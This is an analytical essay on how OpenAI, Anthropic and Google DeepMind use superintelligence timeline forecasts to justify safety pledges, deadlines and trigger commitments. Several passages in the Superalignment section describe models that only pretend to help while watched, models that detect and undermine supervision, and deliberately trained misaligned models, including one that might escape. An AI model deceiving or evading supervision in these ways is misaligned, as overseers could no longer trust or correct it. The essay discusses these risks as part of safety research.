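# Superintelligence timeline forecasts as the stated basis for AI companies' safety commitments

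## How a forecast is used to justify a safety commitment

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured to the problem of keeping superintelligent AI under human control, and gave itself four years to solve it. The company wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade".

Two other leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have reasoned in much the same way. A company says when some level of AI may arrive, then promises safety work or safeguards because time may be short. This reasoning is sounder than it may look to someone who distrusts long-range forecasts, but it establishes less than the promises tend to suggest.

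### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as a skilled human at most intellectual work, though definitions vary and forecast dates depend on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays fixed, the framing of the question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

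Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most important tasks. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain. According to *AISN 14*, an AI safety newsletter, AGI is about breadth, while a superintelligence would also be to humanity roughly what humanity is to chimpanzees. OpenAI chose superintelligence over AGI as its target because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop and wanted to aim for the harder of the two.

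Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" for systems that match or exceed top human experts in most fields and can work on their own for long periods. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such systems to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The usual methods rely on people judging the system's behaviour, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

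Compute is the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A company can use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models or do safety research.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop that begins when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, includes this loop in a model of a single company, where research runs ten times as fast at the end of an 18-month period as at the start, on the same compute. The period starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The 18-month figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

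### Three strengths of forecast

OpenAI's statement that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" is the weakest kind of forecast because it claims only a possibility. Google DeepMind made a similar claim more formally in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its "uncertain timelines assumption" is that a broad range of dates is plausible, including dates before the end of the decade. Such claims are almost impossible to refute, because even if 2030 passes without superintelligence, it may still have been true in 2023 that it could have arrived.

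Forecasters who state a probability open themselves to more criticism. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative" AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Without the forecast, he wrote, AI risk would probably still be a focus area, but a lower priority.

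A forecast sounds strongest when it gives a date, as when Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that single dates mislead because they compress a wide spread of possibilities into a point. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, whose most likely year for AI as good as top experts is 2028. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord says that if someone summarises this forecast as "four years", almost everyone will hear "between three and five".

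Sarma and colleagues likewise rate specific dates as weak evidence, but treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal. The argument for starting safety work early also needs a probability that superintelligence will arrive by a given year, which a forecast doesn't provide if it only names a date or says that superintelligence "could" arrive.

### The lead-time argument

Suppose that a piece of safety work takes *L* years and starts at time *s*, counted from today. It finishes at *s* + *L*. The technology that the work has to make safe arrives at some unknown time *T*. The work is late if the technology gets there first, so

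$$P(\text{late}) = P(T < s + L).$$

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years and a 30% chance within 7, and the safety work takes 4 years. A company that starts now runs a 10% risk that superintelligence arrives before the work is done. If it waits 3 years, it finishes in year 7 and the risk triples to 30%, even though the forecaster thinks superintelligence will probably take more than 7 years.

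Waiting provides some information, but perhaps not much. Suppose the forecaster had put a 6% chance on arrival in the first three years (also an invented figure), and nothing arrives in that time. The risk for work that starts then is about 26% instead of 30%. Ord doubts that waiting will provide much better information, because the uncertainty is unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses remain.

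Whether the 20-point difference justifies starting now depends on the stakes. Suppose AGI arriving before the company is prepared would cause 100 units of harm, and the safety work has an even chance of preventing it. Starting now then prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 more units of expected harm than starting in three years, and a company should start now if that benefit is worth more than the expense of bringing the work forward. When the harm is a catastrophe, even a modest probability of early arrival easily justifies starting now. The argument therefore holds even if AGI is probably decades away. To rebut it, a critic has to show that the chance of early arrival is negligible, that the work is quick, or that work done now won't help.

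The last two objections remain open because nobody knows *L*. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company has to cut the monthly danger from its final model by a factor of about 57. At the productivity he assumes for safety research, this takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its compute to it. Gan allows 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule can achieve the cut in time. His productivity figure comes from fitting his model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and as he notes, nobody has measured the real one.

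Safety research may also be better if it is done closer to the arrival of superintelligence, because researchers will know more about the systems they have to make safe and may have AI to help them. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would do much of the alignment research itself. If that succeeds, most of the progress will come shortly before superintelligence arrives. Companies would still need to start earlier, because it takes time to build the automated researcher and check that it is trustworthy.

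The formula can also favour a slow project if its payoff is big enough. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have its effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

### Why the forecast does not fix the amount

The lead-time argument is about when to start safety work. How much to spend on it depends on what additional work would achieve, and a forecast provides only part of the information needed to estimate that.

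Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to separate the parts. He compared safety work aimed at AI that comes within 20 years with work aimed at AI that comes 20 to 70 years out. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each further unit adds less than the one before. An extra unit of work on a scenario is then worth

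$$v = \frac{p \times n}{r},$$

where *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant work done today will turn out to be, and *r* is the total effort the problem will receive before the solution has to be ready. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the median, they thought early arrival only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they judged present work on it 1.5 times as relevant, and expected the later problem to receive ten times the effort. Multiplied out, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 is 3.3: the less likely scenario was about three times as good a use of the next unit.

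Cotton-Barratt then changed one assumption, supposing that work today attracts more work tomorrow. In that case, past effort matters instead of total effort, and the ratio drops to 0.66, which favours the later scenario. He also warned that using a different colleague's estimates might reverse the answer. The same forecast can therefore support quite different allocations.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases the case for spending on the size of the risk. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the spending is effective enough. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number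 is. His figures are for a whole economy and don't show what any one company should spend.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that if underpreparing is always worse than overpreparing, one can defend almost any safety budget by citing a possible catastrophe. The forecast that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" is not enough to derive a commitment of 20% of compute rather than 5% or 50%.

### What companies promise

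A **resource pledge** gives safety work a stated share of money, staff or compute, as OpenAI's 20% pledge did. A shorter forecast should increase the annual amount. Ten people can finish a job that needs 40 researcher-years in four years, but finishing it in two takes twenty people, assuming the work divides evenly, which research often doesn't. The forecast should also affect the kind of work. Training students or founding a research field takes a long time to produce results, so a short forecast favours direct work on the problem, while a longer one leaves time for the field to grow. People disagree about how far to favour work suited to short timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* puts the best returns on preventing an AI takeover at timelines of two to ten years, with direct work best at the shorter end. In a reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism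 Forum's page for *Broad Timelines*, a commenter argues that most people should plan for short timelines.

A **deadline goal** is a promise to finish something by a date. OpenAI gave itself four years, and Anthropic has published a list of dated safety goals since 2026. The forecast limits how late the deadline can be. A company that tolerates a 10% risk of being late must finish by the year in which the probability that superintelligence has arrived reaches 10%. If a new forecast moves that year from the fourth to the second, the company can add people, attempt less or accept more risk. If it just keeps the old deadline, it is accepting more risk, even if it doesn't say so. A longer forecast lets the company move the deadline back, or keep it and have a lower risk of being late.

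A **trigger commitment** takes effect when a stated condition is met. Karnofsky (2024) gives the standard form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with deployment delayed if necessary. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that this approach appeals because companies can prepare for dangerous capabilities without slowing development unnecessarily. In principle, the date doesn't matter, since the duty is the same whether capability X appears next year or in 2045. Sarma and colleagues favour this approach for security measures because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.

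The forecast still affects how a company prepares. Mitigation Y may take years to build, so the lead-time argument applies to it in full. A shorter forecast should make a company start on Y sooner and test its models more often. A longer one allows a later start and less frequent testing, but the threshold stays the same. Google DeepMind drew a related conclusion from its uncertain timelines, that developers need an "anytime" approach, which they could put in place if AGI came early. A company that isn't ready may have to give up a model, because under the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies undertake, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

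### Why a short forecast makes a promise harder to keep

A forecast that strengthens the case for a pledge can also increase what the company gives up by keeping it. In a second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and then raises safety to 20%. If the extra compute comes from serving customers, the company gives up a third of the compute that earns its revenue. If it comes from capability research, that share falls from 50% to 35%. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so research slows by about 16%. On his other assumptions, a run that would have taken 18 months takes about 20.

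Two months is a quarter to a half of the leading country's lead over its closest rival, which the AI Futures Project estimates at only four to eight months. Companies within one country may well be closer than that. The two months also fall in the period when better models speed up the research behind the next ones. They would hardly matter to a company that expected superintelligence in 2060, but a company that believes its own short forecast has the strongest reason both to fund safety work and to keep its chips on capability research.

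Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development. When a company publishes a short timeline to explain its safety budget, its investors and competitors also read that forecast.

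## The first cases: OpenAI's 2018 Charter and Anthropic's 2023 statement of views

OpenAI made a promise about this conflict of interest five years before the Superalignment pledge. In April 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory, it published its Charter, a short statement of the principles behind its mission. OpenAI wrote that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

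### A trigger that is itself a forecast

OpenAI left the details of this stop-and-assist commitment to "case-by-case agreements", but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Success presumably means building AGI, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Like other trigger commitments, this one works without a date. OpenAI gave none in the Charter and called the timeline uncertain. But the condition is a probability, and a company can't test whether a competitor has a 45% or a 55% chance of reaching AGI in two years the way it can test whether a model helps people design pathogens. Two competent forecasters with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether the condition had been met.

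OpenAI named nobody to settle such a disagreement, so by default OpenAI decides. It would have a reason not to conclude that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, because it would then have to give up the race. It would also have poor information, since companies keep their most advanced work secret. The rival would know more, but its word wouldn't settle the matter, because an optimistic forecast attracts money and staff.

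The trigger also comes late. If AGI has a better-than-even chance of arriving within two years, two years of safety work started that day will probably finish too late. The Charter promises safety research in any case, and the clause could add time at the end, because a leading project with one fewer competitor has more room to slow down. That would help a good deal in a race between two laboratories, but much less if several others were close behind.

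Amodei's January 2025 forecast pointed to the technology arriving in 2026 or 2027. The forecast could support an argument that the condition has been met, but it isn't enough by itself, because OpenAI's clause is about a particular project getting there first. Anthropic is a natural candidate for the project OpenAI would assist, since it presents itself as a company that exists for the sake of safety. The end of Amodei's window was almost three years away when he spoke and two years away by January 2026, if he still held the forecast. OpenAI could accept those dates and still expect to get there first.

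### What became of the clause

The clause nearly disappeared in a corporate restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and to end the non-profit's control over it. The proposal did not mention keeping the Charter, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan.

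The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states. Both negotiated changes before letting a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission."

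Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had thereby committed itself again to stop and assist, and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaign also pointed out that the commitment would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The California agreement is enforceable in a San Francisco court, but the duty it states most plainly is to publish the Charter. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission or reduces the non-profit's special shareholder rights, but editing the Charter is not among the changes listed as requiring notice.

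Six months later OpenAI published a new set of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Stop-and-assist is not among them. Desmarais (2026) compared the text with the Charter in a Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a competitor.

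Desmarais went a little too far in treating the two documents as an old and a new version of the same text. Altman didn't mention the Charter or withdraw it. OpenAI's website still carried it in August 2026 with the clause unchanged, and the agreements with the two states remained in place. But Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he didn't explain why he left out the earlier document's best-known promise.

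Altman comes closest to the 2018 clause in a sentence about future periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader in one respect, since OpenAI might hold back over an unsolved problem even while it was in the lead. But Altman only expects such periods and doesn't commit the company to anything when they come. He also doesn't say what would start one, so an outsider couldn't tell when it had begun.

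OpenAI's other statements in 2026 follow the new principles. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as the guide to its work. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They credited commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. In 2018 the company had described competition as a danger. The two views are compatible, since its concern in 2018 was about the last stretch before AGI, but the emphasis has clearly changed.

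In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to stop-and-assist and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The campaign did not claim that the trigger had been met. It wanted the answer in the first annual public report that the California agreement requires, due around the end of October.

The clause has therefore become less prominent, though OpenAI never formally repealed it. OpenAI kept it on its website and accepted the Charter as a condition of its restructuring, then presented its work to the public under principles that omit the clause. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the company has never had to say publicly how it would decide that the clause applied.

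### The forecast in Anthropic's third footnote

The Charter has a trigger but no timeline. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. *Core views* gives a timeline and roughly derives it. Its main text claims only loosely that AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions could start to arrive soon, "perhaps in the coming decade". The numbers are in the third footnote.

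The derivation relies on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Members of Anthropic's founding team had worked on these in 2019 and later led the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In the footnote, Anthropic compared two past increases in training compute with one it expected. The last column below converts its figures into doublings.

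| Period | Increase in compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 250x | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 to the best models of 2023 | about 50x (a guess) | 5.6 |
| The following five years | around 1,000x (projected) | 10.0 |

GPT-2 could barely keep a short text coherent, while GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. Anthropic attributed most of that gain to the extra compute. It argued that if the scaling laws held, a further 1,000-fold increase in compute would bring a jump in capability "significantly larger" than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

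The projected jump is four times as large when measured as a raw multiple, but only about 25% larger when measured in doublings of compute. Doublings are the better guide because, under the scaling laws, each one cuts a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion.

The argument is weakest at its next step. Many people at Anthropic felt that a jump of this size could bring human-level performance across most tasks. Scaling laws can't establish that, because they predict how well a model will do at its training objective, such as guessing the next word, and are a poor guide to which jobs it will be able to do. Anthropic described the step as "intuition – albeit informed intuition", called the method imperfect, and said the vast majority of its internal disagreement was about this step.

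Anthropic concluded only that the available facts jointly support "a greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade. The compute projection runs to 2028 and the probability to 2033, so the forecast allows for some delay. The forecast would have been more aggressive if it had included algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more from the same compute, which Anthropic thought was improving exponentially.

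The main text gives a second, higher probability. After describing a future in which most or all knowledge work may be automatable before long, Anthropic conceded that "this whole picture may be completely wrongheaded". It thought the picture "more likely than not" to be right, but added that its work on AI might have biased its judgment. This is consistent with the 10% figure, which is a minimum for a fairly definite event within ten years, and which Anthropic claimed anyone could support from public facts. The higher probability is the company's own opinion of a vaguer picture with no date.

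Anthropic's case for action is the usual lead-time argument, and it requires only the lower figure. The company argued that even if its staff were biased, nobody could confidently dismiss the picture, so companies, governments and civil society should put serious effort into preparing.

### Checking the compute projection

Of all the steps in the footnote, the compute projection is the easiest to check. A thousandfold increase in five years means annual growth of

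$$1000^{1/5} \approx 4.0.$$

This assumption was not aggressive compared with the past growth Anthropic reported. In the main text, Anthropic put growth for the largest models in the mid-2010s at ten times a year, which compounds to 100,000x over five years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows about 1,000x to 3,100x in five years, so Anthropic's figure is at the bottom of the range.

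Estimates for individual models show similar growth. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released six days after Anthropic published its statement, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is some 67 times its figure for GPT-3, fairly close to Anthropic's guess of 50x. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. The increase is roughly 24-fold in 28 months, or 3.9 times a year. By these outside estimates, which could be off by a good deal, the projection was on schedule in mid-2025. To meet it in full, the largest training run would have to grow about another fortyfold between then and March 2028.

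The comparison uses the largest known model at each date, and not every developer increased its compute as quickly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. Some of the improvement in this period therefore came from better methods, which Anthropic had left out of its calculation. The footnote was thus a better forecast of compute than of the sources of progress. A correct compute projection also doesn't show that the intuition that followed it was right.

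### What Anthropic concluded from the forecast

Anthropic drew three conclusions about how to work, each of which relied on a premise besides the forecast. It did not promise a share of its compute or set a deadline.

Anthropic concluded that safety researchers must work on frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. This conclusion also assumes that small models are a poor guide to large ones. Anthropic expected many of its most serious concerns to arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work at all. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Another is Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI that applies written principles. Researchers would also need large models to learn how safety properties change with size, and to produce convincing evidence if such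 models turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic added that ordinary customer access to another company's models wouldn't be enough, because some of this research requires training a model or examining its internals.

Anthropic's second conclusion was to spread its research across a "portfolio", because nobody knew how hard alignment would be. It divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and safety research mostly speeds up the benefits and helps with problems such as misuse. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its work to matter most in this scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world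 stops building such systems.

The pessimistic scenario might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so Anthropic chose to assume it might be in the pessimistic one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It didn't say how much evidence would be sufficient. That omission is more serious if the forecast timeline is short, because there is less time to collect evidence before someone has to decide.

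Third, Anthropic said it would soon make "externally legible commitments", meaning commitments that outsiders can check. It would develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. This was a plan for a trigger commitment, and Anthropic had not yet set the threshold or the standards.

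### The same forecast as a reason to build

One objection to Anthropic's first conclusion is that a company that builds frontier models to study their safety helps bring potentially catastrophic AI closer. Anthropic would then be using its forecast that such AI may be only a decade away to justify work that makes the forecast more likely to come true.

The lead-time formula shows what is at stake. In its simple form, the arrival time *T* doesn't depend on what the company does. Suppose now that access to frontier models shortens the safety work by *a* years, while the company's own building brings the technology forward by *b* years. Then

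$$P(\text{late}) = P(T - b < s + L - a) = P(T < s + L - (a - b)).$$

Building frontier models reduces the risk that safety research will be finished too late only if the time it saves on that research (*a*) is larger than the time by which it brings superintelligence forward (*b*). If frontier access shortens a four-year safety project to three years and the extra competition brings superintelligence forward by six months, the project gains six months relative to superintelligence. If the competition brings it forward by eighteen months, the project loses six months, even if the research is good.

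Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off but estimated neither quantity. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating dangerous technologies, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, which would dramatically slow "vital research".

Anthropic's case that *a* is large rests on its reasons for needing frontier models. These are plausible, but a good deal of useful work, including some of Anthropic's own, didn't need such models in 2023. Anthropic reported early success in reverse-engineering small language models. It also planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to be dangerous, and thought that doing the same with larger models carried obvious risks. Anthropic could reply that results from small models are worth little until someone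 has checked them on large ones.

To keep *b* small, Anthropic generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable. It also trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This is a reasonable defence for a company that follows others, because another model like those already available adds little to the race, although it still increases the pressure on the leaders and the demand for chips and researchers. The defence fails once the company's own model is the best available.

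This assumes that others will build the technology anyway. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer progress to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". That answer is incomplete for a frontier developer, which, unlike an academic laboratory, has some influence over the outcome it anticipates. This influence matters more when the developer's forecast is shorter.

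OpenAI had made much the same case for building. In the Charter, just after promising to stop competing, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, also defends releasing the models. The company argued that if people get successively stronger systems, they can adapt while the stakes are low, and nobody has to get AGI right on the first try. That is a real benefit if the releases don't speed up development of the next system. Anthropic's experience with Claude in 2022 suggests that research access, at least, doesn't require a public release.

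Outsiders would be able to check Anthropic's promised commitments, unlike the rest of its answer. Anthropic would continue building only if it met safety standards, so it could take part in the race and still have a stated point at which it would stop. It published the first version of these commitments in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy.

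## OpenAI's Superalignment pledge of July 2023

On 5 July 2023, four months after Anthropic published *Core views*, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Anthropic had said only that it would make checkable commitments soon, but OpenAI promised an amount of compute (a resource pledge) and set a target date (a deadline goal). The announcement contains no promise to stop or slow down if the work fails, so OpenAI made no trigger commitment.

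Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the short blog post announcing the team they would lead. Leike explained most of the reasoning later in interviews.

### The forecast and the deadline

OpenAI devoted one sentence to its forecast that superintelligence could arrive this decade. It gave no probability and did not show how it reached the forecast, whereas Anthropic had published at least a rough calculation.

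Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had given a longer timeline. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Their recommendations were mostly political. They wanted leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, and an international authority like the one for nuclear energy to inspect the largest projects. They also described the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe as an open research question, which Superalignment was OpenAI's attempt to answer.

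OpenAI's May 2023 statement gave a horizon of ten years, or 2033, while its July pledge said "this decade", which ends around 2030. The statements don't contradict each other, since each claims only a possibility. But OpenAI moved its horizon forward by about three years in six weeks without giving a reason, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or only changed its wording.

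The four-year deadline doesn't follow from the forecast. It ran to July 2027, well before the end of the decade. In an interview with Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin passed on a listener's question about whether four years was roughly when he expected AGI. Leike didn't give a date. He described the deadline as a middle ground, saying that nobody knew how much time there was and that the team wanted an ambitious target it could still meet.

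Leike gave a similar answer to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He wanted a deadline early enough to be useful if AI progress was very fast, but late enough to feel achievable. This is a sensible way to set a target under uncertainty. But Leike didn't say how likely superintelligence was to arrive before mid-2027, so nobody could work out how much risk of being late OpenAI had accepted.

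### The problem and the standard for solving it

OpenAI assumed that human supervision wouldn't scale. The main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This requires people to be able to tell which answer is better. Leike told Wiblin that they mostly could for ChatGPT, because its tasks were fairly simple, but that this would fail once systems did things people barely understood. RLHF trains a model to avoid mistakes that a human would find, but the developer wants it to avoid anything the model knows to be a mistake. While people are watching, a model that only pretends to help can look identical to one that wants to help.

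In a footnote, OpenAI added that other assumptions might also fail. Models might stop behaving well in situations unlike their training, or become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

The goal was to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence. Leike took this to mean working out how to align a system with a given set of human values when the system is vastly smarter than people, may run much faster and can collaborate with many copies of itself. Choosing the values and deciding who may build such systems were separate problems. OpenAI said its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT would continue elsewhere in the company.

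According to another footnote, a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem had been solved. If OpenAI did not reach very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help everyone plan.

This is a stricter test than the company's own opinion, and Leike defended it well. He told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and that the team couldn't audit OpenAI because it wasn't independent of the company. But OpenAI didn't say who speaks for the community or how much agreement would be enough. Leike said that experts disagreed a great deal about how hard the problem was, so some would probably have rejected any solution the team offered.

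### The plan and its milestones

OpenAI planned for human researchers to build and align an automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to have it work on the rest of the problem. Leike expected the team to have about 30 people by the end of 2023 and probably never more than a hundred.

He pictured AI taking over research one kind of task at a time. If people still do a fraction *h* of the work, and the automated part is fast and cheap, each person's output rises by a factor of up to 1/*h*. Automating 90% of the work raises output up to 10 times, and automating 99.9% raises it up to 1,000 times. Most of the benefit comes at the end, when AI takes over the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as deciding which experiments are worth doing.

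To make such a system trustworthy, the team planned to train it with help from other AI systems, for example one that points out bugs in a program so that a person only has to confirm them. OpenAI calls this scalable oversight. The team would then check the trained model using separate methods, including automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Leike said these models would pursue harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, because a model that had learned to escape might actually escape.

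He gave Filan a rough schedule, working back from the deadline. By mid-2025 the team should have a good sense of which techniques would align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026 the researcher should be mostly finished, and by mid-2027 it should have helped solve alignment for superintelligence.

Leike said the second milestone depended on sufficiently capable models existing by then. The team had tried GPT-4 for alignment research and found it was not smart enough. He said slower progress might make the project take longer "but for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, the team might not have four years and would have to adapt its plan.

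The lead-time formula needs a change to cover this plan, because part of the safety work now has to wait for AI progress. Suppose a model capable of alignment research arrives at time *A*, people need *K* years to develop the techniques for aligning it, and the automated researcher then needs *m* years to do the rest. With *s* as the start of the project and *T* as the arrival of superintelligence, as before,

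$$P(\text{late}) = P\big(T < \max(A,\ s + K) + m\big).$$

The maximum is needed because the last stage can't begin until both the model and the techniques exist. On Leike's schedule, *K* is about three years and *m* about one. Slower progress didn't worry him because it moves both *A* and *T* back. The plan runs out of time if superintelligence arrives less than *m* years after the first capable research model, and starting early doesn't help with that. Leike considered a very fast transition "reasonably likely". He proposed to handle it with automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week, which would require a great deal of compute.

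Filan also asked what would happen if capable models arrived on time but the alignment techniques didn't. Leike replied that the team was accountable for its goal and would have to tell the public if it failed. What happened next would depend on the state of the world. OpenAI might somehow get more time, or it might need a different approach. He agreed that this was a fairly high-level answer. The duty to report a failure also appears only in the interview. OpenAI's footnote discusses how its findings might be useful.

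In a small market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, traders gave a 23% chance that OpenAI would admit after 2027 that it didn't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Even a statement that the company hadn't solved the problem yet but was optimistic would count as an admission.

Leike worried more about an unclear result than an obvious failure. He imagined a system that was probably aligned, a few experts who still had doubts, and a delay that cost perhaps a billion dollars a week. Each week the experts would report inconclusive tests, and the pressure to release would grow. He hoped to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment. Better measurements would help, but experts might still disagree, and OpenAI hadn't said who would decide in that case.

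### What 20% meant, and why OpenAI chose it

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Over the next four years" refers to when OpenAI would use the compute, but a quick reader could think the pledge included compute it had yet to buy. The South China Morning Post repeated the ambiguity in its news report. Even Nat McAleese, a member of the team, described the pledge on Twitter as 20% of all of OpenAI's compute.

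Leike told both interviewers that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus all it had put in purchase orders for. Counting orders makes the pledge larger than 20% of the compute already running. A company running 100 units with another 100 on order, for example, would be pledging 40 units, or 40% of what it is running. But the amount is fixed, so its share falls as the company's total compute grows. If, for illustration, the total tripled every year, the pledge would fall from 20% of the total to under 7% after one year and about 0.25% after four.

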